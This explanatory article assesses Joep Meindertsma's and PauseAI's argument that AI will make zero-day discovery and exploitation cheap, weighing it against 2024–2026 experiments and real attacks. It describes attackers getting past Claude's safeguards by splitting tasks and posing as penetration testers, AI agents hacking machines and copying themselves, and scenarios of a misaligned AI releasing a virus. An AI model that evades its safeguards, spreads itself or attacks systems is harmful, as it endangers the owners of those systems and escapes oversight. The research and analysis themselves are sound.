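# Joep Meindertsma's warnings about AI and hacking

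## Who Meindertsma is and what he says about AI and hacking

Joep Meindertsma is a Dutch database engineer and software entrepreneur. In 2023 he founded PauseAI, a protest and lobbying group that wants governments to halt the training of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of his campaigning concerns human extinction, but he also warns about hacking, which is closer to his own trade. Software contains unnoticed mistakes, some of which let an outsider take over the machine it runs on. Finding them has so far taken rare skill and a lot of money. Meindertsma argues that AI will make finding them cheap, so many more people will be able to break into the computers society depends on.

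### From databases to protests

Before PauseAI, Meindertsma co-founded Argu, an open-source platform meant to involve citizens in political decisions. He then headed Ontola, a software firm that aims to give people more control over their data. He told host Spencer Greenberg in the podcast episode *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (Clearer Thinking, 2024) that for about seven years he thought of AI safety as an interesting abstract problem that would not come up in his lifetime. OpenAI's language models GPT-3 and GPT-4, which can write prose and computer code, changed his mind. Around the launch of GPT-4, he cried every few days for perhaps two months.

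Meindertsma put his job on hold and started PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, the group's first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels; by his count, seven people took part. PauseAI now has chapters in many countries, and he chairs its board but no longer runs it from day to day. Maxime Fournes, a former machine learning engineer who had led the French branch, took over as chief executive around December 2025, according to PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*. PauseAI's publications on hacking since then therefore state the organisation's position, which Meindertsma presumably shares.

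Meindertsma wants to pause new training runs for the largest models but leave existing models legal. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had asked for a six-month pause, while PauseAI wants the pause to last until developers can build "provably safe" AI. To him, that means a mathematical guarantee that a model will not escape human control or help someone make a biological or cyber weapon. He admitted to Greenberg that he did not know how to build such a system, or even exactly how to define one. In a 2023 opinion article, he and Otto Barten, who directs the Existential Risk Observatory, proposed a more concrete limit, which AI companies passed long ago. They wanted governments to prohibit training any model likely to exceed GPT-4, judging by the amount of computation used to train it.

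### Some terms from computer security

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. For example, a website's login form might pass whatever a visitor types straight to the database. A visitor who types a database command instead of a name may then get back the whole customer list. An *exploit* is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to break in or take control. Developing an exploit can be hard, and many vulnerabilities never get one.

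A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about, so no fix exists. Once they learn of it, they can write a fix, or patch, but every owner of an affected machine still has to install it. The *window of vulnerability* is the time from when an attacker can first use the flaw until the owner installs the fix.

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called its *weights*. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own computers, and the company that trained it cannot switch that copy off or see how it is used.

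### The argument of April 2024

Meindertsma was worried about zero-days from the start. They were what scared him most, as Khatsenkova reported in *Could AI lead us to extinction?* (2023) a few weeks after he founded PauseAI. He gave his fullest account of the reasoning in April 2024, on Clearer Thinking, where he said that he tends to focus on cyber risk because of his background in software engineering. It goes like this:

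1. GPT-4 can already find some vulnerabilities when someone gives it a program's code.
2. If that ability becomes superhuman, an AI will be able to find zero-days in all sorts of software.
3. A zero-day now costs about $100,000. If the price drops to a few cents, a lot of people can find a lot of them in a short time.
4. Most of those people will use the AI to repair software. A small number will use it to break in, or just to cause as much havoc as they can.
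5. The attackers have the advantage of time, because the defenders need a couple of weeks on average to patch existing systems.

Only the claim about GPT-4 described something that existed when he spoke. The prediction about zero-days has since largely come true. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities without human guidance, including zero-days in decades-old code, according to *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* by CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions.

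Meindertsma moved from "vulnerabilities" to "exploits" without noting the difference, which weakens his argument about price. Somebody who pays $100,000 is normally buying an exploit, not just the knowledge that a flaw exists. The seller has found the flaw, worked out how to use it, made the method reliable and kept quiet about it. An AI that only points out flaws does just the first part of that work. For the price to fall to cents, the AI has to write the exploits too. His point about scarcity is better supported. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, also expects AI to drive more zero-day attacks. He explains in NYU Tandon's *AI agents are getting better at writing code* that such attacks are rare because very few people can both find new vulnerabilities and build exploits for them.

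The argument depends mostly on timing. If an attacker and a defender run the same AI on the same program and find the same flaw on the same day, the attacker might need only an afternoon to write an exploit. The defender has to write, test and release a fix, then wait for thousands of organisations to install it. Every machine stays vulnerable until it has the fix. A tool that helps both sides equally at finding flaws can therefore still favour the attacker for a few weeks, which is why Meindertsma takes little comfort from the fact that most people are honest. But if defenders get the AI a few months earlier, they may have fixed the flaw before any attacker can look for it.

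He did not think that keeping a model private would guarantee such a head start. He told Greenberg that an AI able to "hack every system on the planet" would be dangerous even if it stayed on a company's servers, because somebody could leak or steal the weights. He cited Meta's Llama, whose weights had leaked, as a precedent. He also expected tests before release to miss some abilities, partly because users can make a finished model more capable by connecting it to other software. He conceded much of Greenberg's objection that an AI able to debug code would almost certainly be able to find flaws in other people's code.

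Meindertsma said he was talking about an AI whose dangerous abilities might be in cybersecurity alone. It would not have to be a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at practically everything. He compared an AI's abilities to spikes of different lengths on a circular chart, and argued that some combinations of spikes are dangerous even if not all of them are long.

In the article Meindertsma wrote with Barten, by contrast, a superintelligence hacks for its own ends. They wrote that it could break into large parts of the internet to use the hardware, or into the financial system to get money to pay people for whatever it needs done. An experiment in which a model finds zero-days for a person who asks for them is directly relevant to what Meindertsma told Greenberg. It also shows that a superintelligence would be able to do what the article describes, but not that it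 would try.

### Seven zero-days or four

To show how costly zero-days are, Meindertsma brought up Stuxnet, the virus discovered in 2010 that attacked Iranian nuclear facilities. He said it used seven zero-days, more than any other virus. The usual count is four, all in Microsoft Windows.

The mistake doesn't weaken his argument. He wanted to show that even a virus that governments were probably behind used only a handful of zero-days, and four makes that point slightly better than seven. At his price of $100,000 each, four would cost $400,000 and seven would cost $700,000. A state could easily afford either sum and most other people could not, but at a few cents each, either number would cost almost nothing. The mistake suggests that he was quoting figures from memory. He also gave no source for that price or for the couple of weeks, so it seems best to treat both as rough estimates.

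### PauseAI's page on cyber risk

Stuxnet is also an example in PauseAI's *Cybersecurity risks from frontier AI models*, a page on the group's website ("frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given time). The page has no date or named author. PauseAI's *Legal Information* lists Meindertsma as the contact for the foundation behind the site, but that doesn't show that he wrote any particular page. The text is PauseAI's, though the reasoning is so close to Meindertsma's that he may well have contributed to it.

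PauseAI likewise argues that potent cyber weapons have always been difficult to create, and it puts the cost of developing Pegasus, a program for spying on phones, at hundreds of millions of dollars. It says a sufficiently advanced AI would let anyone make such weapons without a team of specialists. One of its examples doesn't fit this argument. Mirai, a network of hijacked cameras and routers that knocked major websites offline in 2016, spread by trying factory-set passwords and needed no zero-day. Attackers can already do a good deal of damage without rare skills, and readily available zero-days would let them do more.

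PauseAI says attackers could break into or disable critical infrastructure such as oil pipelines and power grids, steal from banks, or manipulate the stock market. They could also target military equipment, since weapons and sensors increasingly depend on wireless connections and complex software. The group also mentions new kinds of attack that AI makes possible, such as working out a password from the sound of someone typing it during an online call.

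PauseAI's worst case is a single virus that carries many zero-days. An AI would search the source code of every operating system and other software for them, and whoever controlled the AI would combine them in one program. That program could infect almost any computer through Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or a network cable and give its controller full command of the machine. The controller could then copy the data, use the processor, encrypt the files for ransom, or shut the machine down permanently. PauseAI imagines criminals making such a virus for money, and a state or terrorist group making one to cause destruction. It says a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, could also create and release the virus by itself. A virus designed to disable as many devices as possible could make payments, transport, supply chains and electricity all fail together. As evidence that a disaster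 of this size is plausible, PauseAI cites a survey in which 93% of cybersecurity experts thought a catastrophic cyber event likely within two years.

According to PauseAI, all this can happen only if three conditions hold:

- An AI acquires the ability to find zero-days.
- Bad actors get hold of that AI, because its weights leak, because its maker publishes them, or because the bad actors trained it themselves.
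- Defenders do not patch the vulnerabilities before somebody uses the weapon.

PauseAI gives two reasons for expecting defenders to be too slow if the AI is widely available. Writing, releasing and installing a patch takes far longer than attacking, and an attacker needs to find only one vulnerability while defenders need to find all of them. The second reason applies to an attacker who wants to get into one particular network. It applies less to the universal virus, which needs a working exploit for every operating system it is meant to infect, and often several for each, since one flaw may let a program in and another give it full control.

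The chance of the disaster is the product of three chances: that the ability appears, that bad actors then get it, and that the flaws are still open when they do. PauseAI gives no numbers, but if each step had an even chance, the disaster would have a one in eight chance. Removing any one condition would prevent it. PauseAI offers remedies for each, but would prefer that nobody train such an AI.

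The condition about bad actors is too narrow, however. Most people who use a powerful AI never have its weights but pay to use it over the internet, where the company's safeguards are supposed to make it refuse harmful requests. Meindertsma told Greenberg that users had found ways around the safeguards of virtually every language model released so far. A criminal who does the same has the ability he needs without any leak of the weights. PauseAI's own scenario also includes a misaligned AI that releases a virus by itself. Such an AI does not have to fall into anybody's hands, so the conditions leave this case out.

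### How near he thought the danger was

In June 2023 Meindertsma told Euronews, in Khatsenkova's article, that there was "a real chance that in the next couple of months" someone would invent a superintelligent machine. Nobody did, which counts against his sense of timing in 2023. But that forecast was about superintelligence, and he gave no date for the arrival of an AI that finds zero-days everywhere.

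He was more careful by April 2024. He agreed with Greenberg that a pause can come too early, since AI is also valuable, and asked how much risk people would accept before stopping. They could wait until the date by which half of AI researchers expect superhuman AI, stop at the date given by the earliest tenth, or stop once the chance reaches 1%. He believed the chance that the next training run would produce a dangerous AI was already above 1%, and concluded that it was time to pause. That estimate covers dangerous AI of every kind, including AI that escapes control or helps make biological weapons, so hacking must account for only part of it.

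PauseAI's page on cyber risk is similarly restrained. Citing several experiments with GPT-4, it says that AI models are not yet as good at hacking as the best humans and calls the present danger "limited", but it warns that capabilities "can jump quite suddenly". Meindertsma had argued to Greenberg that jumps should be expected because training runs are so expensive that companies have little incentive to take small steps. He also said that the companies themselves have trouble predicting what their next model will be able to do.

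Meindertsma barely mentioned hacking in a July 2025 interview with the legal newsletter Corporate Crime Reporter, published as *Joep Meindertsma on the Existential Threat Posed by Artificial Intelligence*. He talked about superintelligence, stopping AI before it can contribute to AI research, and monitoring who buys AI chips. He mentioned computers in passing, saying that a superintelligence shut inside a machine could still send emails, fake phone calls and "control computers all across the world". He had described this danger in his article with Barten, but had explained a different one to Greenberg. The questions were about extinction, so this one interview is weak evidence that his focus had changed. Still, no later interview or article in English or Dutch is known in which he returns to cyber risk, although he may have done so on social media.

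PauseAI has returned to this warning in much stronger terms. *Anthropic has just built an AI that could take down the internet*, again published without a named author, was PauseAI's response to Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It called Mythos the first model that would pose a credible risk of "civilisational catastrophe" if its maker released it openly. By then it was clear that an AI could find zero-days. That left the other two conditions, which Anthropic had tried to address by withholding the model from the public and giving a group of technology and security companies access so they could patch first. PauseAI accepted that a large-scale disaster might not be imminent while Mythos stayed "behind closed doors", but expected that a comparable model could reach less responsible hands within months.

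## Experiments on what AI models can hack

PauseAI's first condition was that an AI can find zero-days. As evidence that this is possible, the group's page on cyber risk cites four experiments from the first half of 2024, all using GPT-4. They are weaker evidence than the page suggests. GPT-4 could exploit fairly simple flaws, mostly in websites, and on real software it did much better when it was told what the flaw was. The models of 2026 can do far more than GPT-4 could.

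### GPT-4 in 2024

Three of the four experiments came from computer scientists at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. They turned GPT-4 into an *AI agent*, a language model that uses tools such as a browser and a command line to work through a task in many steps on its own. The first experiment was *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* by Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024). They built test websites with 15 different vulnerabilities, isolated them from the internet and asked the agent to hack them without telling it which flaw to look for. The agent had five attempts at each vulnerability, each lasting up to ten minutes. GPT-4 exploited 11 of the 15 (73%) at least once and succeeded in 43% of all attempts. GPT-3.5 exploited only one, and the eight openly available models tested failed every time.

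The agent had less success on real websites. The team picked about 50 that looked old and neglected, and the agent found one flaw, on a site that held no personal information. In *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (2024), the security specialist Chris Rohlf criticized the team for not comparing GPT-4 with ordinary hacking tools, which have long found the same kinds of flaws by trial and error. Without that comparison, it is hard to say whether the agent gave attackers abilities they didn't already have.

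PauseAI also points out that the ability shown in this experiment came to light 18 months after GPT-4 finished training. That does support Meindertsma's view that tests before release will miss some abilities, and for one of the reasons he gave. The agent relied on software that connects GPT-4 to other tools, which OpenAI had released only a few months earlier. It also needed a detailed prompt and a handful of public documents about web attacks. When the researchers removed both, its success rate fell to 13%.

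PauseAI's claim that GPT-4 "outperforms 88% of human hackers" matches a New York University result from a capture-the-flag contest, in which teams break into deliberately flawed programs to retrieve hidden text, the flag. In *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for Solving Offensive Security Challenges*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 26 challenges from the qualifying round of a 2023 contest. It solved 12, which would have placed it 135th among the 1,176 teams, ahead of about 88% of them.

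This result is less impressive than it sounds. GPT-4 had ten attempts at each challenge, and the researchers left out 11 of the original 37, nine of them because they depended heavily on human involvement. The human field was also weak. The median team scored 225 points, GPT-4 scored 1,319 and the winner 5,967, so most of the teams GPT-4 beat had solved only a few challenges. GPT-4 solved fewer than 10% of the problems in every category of *NYU CTF Bench* (2024), a larger collection of contest problems.

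### Published flaws and unknown ones

PauseAI cites a finding that GPT-4 could exploit 87% of the vulnerabilities in a test. The test used *one-days*, which are publicly known vulnerabilities that some owners have not yet fixed. For *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues collected 15 of them, nearly all from the public register of known flaws. They gave a GPT-4 agent the register's description of each flaw and tools including web search. It exploited 13 of the 15 within five attempts, and succeeded in 40% of attempts overall. When the researchers withheld the descriptions, it exploited one.

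A description of a flaw makes it much easier to exploit because it usually names the program, the faulty part and the kind of mistake. The attacker then only has to work out how to trigger the flaw, and often somebody has already published an example. Without a description, the attacker has to check every part of the program for every kind of mistake, and can't be sure there is anything to find. GPT-4 also had difficulty exploiting the flaws it found. Without descriptions, it identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but turned only one of those into a working attack.

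In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Rohlf argued that the agent may not have written the exploits. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them a few lines long and each linked from the US government's entry for that flaw. An agent with web search could have copied them. When he gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw, it failed because the description left out a necessary detail. He tested only that flaw, and he could not repeat the whole experiment because the team had withheld its prompts and code. Shanchieh Yang, who directs research at the Rochester Institute of Technology's cybersecurity institute, also told Gregory (2024) that the 87% might be too high. Fang and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly.

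Rohlf's objection seems right but limited. The 87% measures how well GPT-4 could act on public information, and is little evidence that it could discover anything itself. The objection matters less to somebody who hasn't installed the fix, since a copied exploit does the same damage as an original one. The team estimated that a successful attack cost $8.80, compared with $25 for a human expert's time.

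Two months later, the same laboratory dealt with the copying problem in another experiment. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024) reports a check that the agents did not look the flaws up. One agent explored a website and made a plan, a second assigned the work, and six others, most of them specialists in one kind of attack, tried to break in. The test used 14 website flaws that became public after GPT-4's training data ended. The team exploited 42% of them within five attempts and succeeded in 18% of all attempts. A single agent without descriptions of the flaws did about half as well over five attempts, and two standard vulnerability scanners found nothing.

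PauseAI cites this as proof that AI can exploit zero-days, but people had already found and published all 14 flaws, which were new only to the agents. The security writer Bruce Schneier made the same point in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities* (2024), and asked readers to imagine such agents combined with another AI that finds new flaws. The researchers also knew that every website contained a flaw they could exploit by hand, and gave the agents whatever else an attack needed, such as a user account. A criminal who points an agent at a random website can't be sure that it contains such a flaw. When PauseAI cited these experiments, nobody had shown an AI doing what Meindertsma feared, so the group was right to call the danger "limited".

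PauseAI's page also lists "novel" attacks, but they have little to do with the argument. Working out a password from the sound of typing and sensing people through walls with Wi-Fi are ways of spying that don't involve finding flaws in software. Malware that rewrites itself may be harder to detect, but an attacker still needs a way to get it into a system.

### Finding zero-days

Models from late 2025 still had trouble with new flaws. In *ZeroDayBench*, a test of whether agents can find and patch 22 new critical flaws in open-source programs, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 could not yet do this on their own. But Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, describes in *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* how its tests began turning up real bugs, including three zero-days, although it had not set out to find any.

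*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes how Anthropic tested the model. Anthropic put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph, asking it to find a vulnerability. Many copies ran in parallel, each starting from a different file. The model read the code, guessed where a mistake might be, and ran the program to check. Another copy then reviewed each report and threw out the trivial ones.

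Mythos found thousands of serious flaws and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Human experts reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Rohlf's objection to the one-day study does not apply here, because nobody had published these flaws, so the model could not have copied them from the web or remembered them from its training.

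In the same experiment, about a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, at several hundred dollars each. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. Meindertsma had imagined the price falling from $100,000 to a few cents. It has fallen steeply but is still far above that level.

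Many of the thousands of flaws Mythos found are vulnerabilities without an exploit, so they do not all give an attacker a way into a computer. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine remotely, which could do a lot of damage, but not take control of it. Mythos also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that handles video for much of the internet, but Carlini and colleagues think it would be difficult to exploit. Mythos tried and failed to write an exploit for another flaw, in software that keeps cloud customers' machines apart.

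### Turning flaws into exploits

Meindertsma's argument about price also depends on AI being able to write exploits, an ability that improved abruptly. Anthropic had given its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, a set of flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181. Only a month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. The company had not trained Mythos specifically for hacking, and attributes the gain to general improvements in coding and reasoning. PauseAI had warned about sudden jumps like this one.

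Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos in the evening to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. This is close to what Meindertsma predicted, although engineers at an AI company know more about software than most people who might want to cause havoc.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test of exploit writing, built by a group of universities working with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It contains 898 real vulnerabilities, of which 520 come from ordinary programs, 185 from the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and 193 from the core of the Linux operating system. An agent received a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it, and had two hours to turn them into an exploit that ran unauthorised code. The researchers first switched off standard defences,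 such as one that shuffles a program's memory so attackers cannot predict where anything is. They then switched the defences on and had the agents repeat the tasks they had solved.

| Model | Solved with defences off (of 898) | Solved again with defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |

Old-fashioned defences therefore still stop most of these exploits, though they stop fewer from the stronger models. The benchmark probably understates what the models can do, since each had only one attempt per task. In a longer trial, Mythos kept solving new tasks well after the first two hours. Some of the 898 flaws may also be impossible to exploit, so nobody knows what a perfect score would be. On the other hand, the benchmark leaves out Windows, iPhones and Android phones, all of which a universal virus would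 have to infect.

The agents were given the flaw, so this mainly tested whether they could use it to break in. Mythos broke in 226 times, but in 69 of those cases it used a different flaw. Usually it had come across a more useful one nearby. Occasionally an agent decided that the assigned flaw was useless and searched the program for another.

The average task cost about $35 with GPT-5.5, and the whole test cost roughly $260 for each of the model's 120 successful exploits. Adding several hundred dollars for finding a flaw still brings the total to less than 1% of Meindertsma's $100,000. The comparison makes the AI look better than it should, because buyers who pay $100,000 expect a reliable exploit that works with the defences on.

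Wang and colleagues ran the main test with the companies' safeguards disabled. When they switched OpenAI's safeguards back on, GPT-5.5 failed every task, and in 88% of cases the filter stopped it before it had used any tools. That is encouraging, but the researchers did not try to bypass the filter, and Meindertsma was worried about people who would.

### Taking over a network

To shut down a company, a criminal normally has to move from one machine to the next, collecting passwords and permissions. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute, tested how well AI models can do this in a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps, from looking around to controlling the whole network, and the institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish,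 succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

The institute soon got better results from a newer version of Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported in May 2026 that this version took over the company network in six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. The research group Epoch AI explains that Anthropic had two versions of Mythos Preview, an early one and a much stronger one from April, which went to its partners. Some people who thought Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5 had been looking at results for the early version.

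With ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be luck. The longer trend is more convincing. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Later models have improved further. In an article about how OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face, Epoch AI reports that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol consistently take over the institute's simulated company network.

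But the network in the institute's published tests of Mythos Preview had no security staff and none of the usual monitoring software, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. It also started with access, which a real attacker has to gain first. The institute concluded that Mythos can attack small, weakly defended companies once it is inside, and that the test cannot show whether it could beat good defences. In a real company, one alarm may be enough for somebody to disconnect the machine, so an attack of 32 steps has many chances to fail. Still, plenty of organisations are small and weakly defended, and Meindertsma's argument does not require an AI that can break into all of them.

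### A worm that thinks for itself

PauseAI's worst case was a virus that spreads to almost any computer. The closest experiment is *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), published in June. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Earlier worms carried a fixed set of exploits, so computer owners could stop one by patching the flaws it used. The researchers, most of them in Toronto, built a worm that uses a language model to work out a separate attack for each machine it reaches.

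The worm used an *open-weight* model, one whose weights anyone can download, that was small enough to run on a single graphics processor. When the worm took over a machine with a suitable processor, it installed a copy of the model there. Copies of the worm on weaker machines, such as small connected devices, sent their prompts to that machine. Because the model ran on hijacked computers, no AI company could refuse the worm's requests or switch it off.

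The researchers released it 15 times, for seven days each time, on an isolated network of 33 machines running Linux, Windows and software for connected devices. On average, it gained control of 23 machines and copied itself to 20. Guan and colleagues say it gained control of 73.8% of the network, but 23 of 33 is 70%. The 73.8% seems to be the share of the vulnerabilities it identified, about 31 per run, that it exploited.

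Unlike PauseAI's virus, this worm used no zero-days. The researchers had put common, known weaknesses on every machine. Three of the flaws had become public only in 2026, after the model's training, and the worm exploited them by reading the published warnings. That makes slow patching more dangerous than before, even if attackers find no new flaws. The experiment does not show how far the worm would get on a fully patched network.

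In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) found something similar on a smaller scale. They had models break into a vulnerable machine and install a working copy of an open-weight model on it. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, and the older Opus 4 in 6%. A small open-weight model that fits on one processor copied itself in 33%. In both experiments, people had told the AI to spread, so neither is evidence that a model would do so for its own ends.

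In *A new AI-powered computer worm* (Goldman, 2026), Gary McGraw, who heads a nonprofit for AI security, calls the Toronto worm "bigger than Mythos" because it needed only a generic model that anyone can get. But the worm also needed elaborate software to supply the technical knowledge that small models lack, and the researchers have kept that software private. They also made no effort to hide the worm. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' defences for a living, pointed out to Goldman that real companies have monitoring and login barriers that could greatly change the outcome. A worm that brings its own language model also has to move very large files around a network, which security staff could notice. O'Reilly expects this advantage for defenders to shrink as capable models get smaller.

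## Real attacks and what security experts expect

Experiments show what attackers could do with AI. In the survey that PauseAI cites, over 93% of experts believed that "a far-reaching, catastrophic cyber event is likely in the next two years". The figure is real but has almost nothing to do with AI, so attacks from 2025 and 2026 are much better evidence.

### The 93% figure

The sentence comes word for word from a World Economic Forum press release, *Geopolitical Instability Raises Threat of 'Catastrophic Cyberattack in Next Two Years'* (2023), but it omits part of the survey question. According to the forum's survey report, *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2023* (2023), respondents rated how likely *geopolitical instability* was to lead to such an event. Russia had invaded Ukraine the year before. The forum reached 93% by adding the "very likely" and "moderately likely" answers, each slightly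 under half of the total.

The "experts" were people responsible for security in their organisations, many of them from the forum's own networks or clients of the consultancy Accenture. The survey had 117 responses, but some came from business leaders, so the 93% is based on fewer than 117 people. Most of them probably answered before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. In a separate question, 20% of respondents expected AI and machine learning to have the most influence of any technology on their plans for cyber risk, while 19% chose cloud computing.

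The two years ended in January 2025. Whether the prediction came true depends on what counts as catastrophic. In February 2024, criminals used a stolen password to break into Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical claims. The attack disrupted pharmacies and hospitals for weeks. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day. The crash was the closest event to PauseAI's scenario, but it was an accident. It would have been a better example for PauseAI than the survey, because it showed that one bad program on enough machines can make many services fail at once.

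### The sceptics of 2025

About fifty people from universities, industry and government discussed AI and hacking at a roundtable in Washington on 17 July 2025. They broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had so far been "incremental, not transformative", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026). Criminals and state hackers still relied on deceptive messages, stolen passwords and publicly known flaws, because those methods worked. One participant said that criminals make plenty of money without AI and have little reason to build new tools.

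That is a good objection to Meindertsma's argument about price. A thief who can get into a company with a stolen password gains little from a cheap zero-day. Cheap zero-days would matter more to attackers who want to break into well-protected systems or infect millions of machines at once. The organisers had no obvious motive to play down the danger, since they ran the event jointly with the Future of Life Institute, whose open letter had asked for a six-month pause.

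Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, published in autumn 2025, was similarly calm. John Halstead, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), told the newsletter that damage from cyberattacks "just doesn't seem all that big". NotPetya, a 2017 attack that may be the costliest in history, did about $10 billion of damage, and other very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions. Bruce Schneier said the results of early attempts to have an AI break into a network by itself "aren't great". The philosopher Carissa Véliz was less reassured, pointing out that nobody has past data on a technology this new, so people might feel safer than they are.

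Both assessments were reasonable for their time, but their claims about what AI could do went out of date within a year. The sceptics had warned that this might happen. Transformer's headline included the words "for now at least", and the roundtable's participants said AI agents were quickly becoming more reliable.

### Spies and criminals

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed hackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, concludes with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers chose the targets and built software to direct the agent. Claude then explored the networks, wrote exploits, collected passwords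 and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work, and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

The hackers got into only a small number of their targets. Claude sometimes made up passwords, or reported public information as a secret it had extracted. The hackers got around its safeguards by giving it small, innocent-looking tasks and claiming to be testing a client's defences. They didn't need to steal the model, which confirms that PauseAI's condition about bad actors should include people who have an account. The attack is weaker evidence for Meindertsma's fear that many more people will be able to hack, because a state can already hire skilled hackers. AI saved this group a lot of work, but an amateur might not have known what to ask for. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention any zero-days either.

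Google found a case closer to Meindertsma's argument. In May 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed attackers had developed with AI. Several prominent criminal groups had planned to use it against many victims at once. The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a browser, and it let an attacker skip the login check that follows the password. Google alerted the tool's makers and thinks this may have prevented the attack. The criminals' own mistakes probably hindered them too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

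The exploit was less powerful than the phrase "AI-built zero-day" suggests, because an attacker still needed a valid password. Google inferred that AI was used mainly from the exploit's style, which included textbook formatting, lots of explanatory comments and an invented severity score. The style is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. However, Google notes that the flaw was a contradiction in the program's logic, a kind of mistake that language models are good at spotting and ordinary scanners tend to miss.

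### How far 2026 changed the picture

By September 2026, the most active attackers' use of AI was no longer "incremental". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The Chinese group's methods had spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated, including lone individuals. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They also got into an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. In another attack, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. The report also describes an "exploit foundry" run by Chinese undergraduates, as CyberScoop noted.

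Anthropic chose its most notable cases and can see only what people do with its own models, so the report doesn't show how common such attacks are. It does support Meindertsma's prediction that many more people would be able to hack. Most of these attackers, though, used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and unpatched systems, rather than zero-days, but worked faster and against more targets. Anthropic thinks that commentators worry too much about AI writing exploits and that the bigger risk is AI speeding up every stage of an attack. The roundtable was right that old methods would remain popular, but AI has made those methods much more productive.

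None of the attackers in the report used Mythos or similarly capable models for hacking. They used Anthropic's weaker, publicly available models. This suggests that the restrictions on the strongest models were working, at least at Anthropic. It also means these attacks don't show what criminals could do with Mythos.

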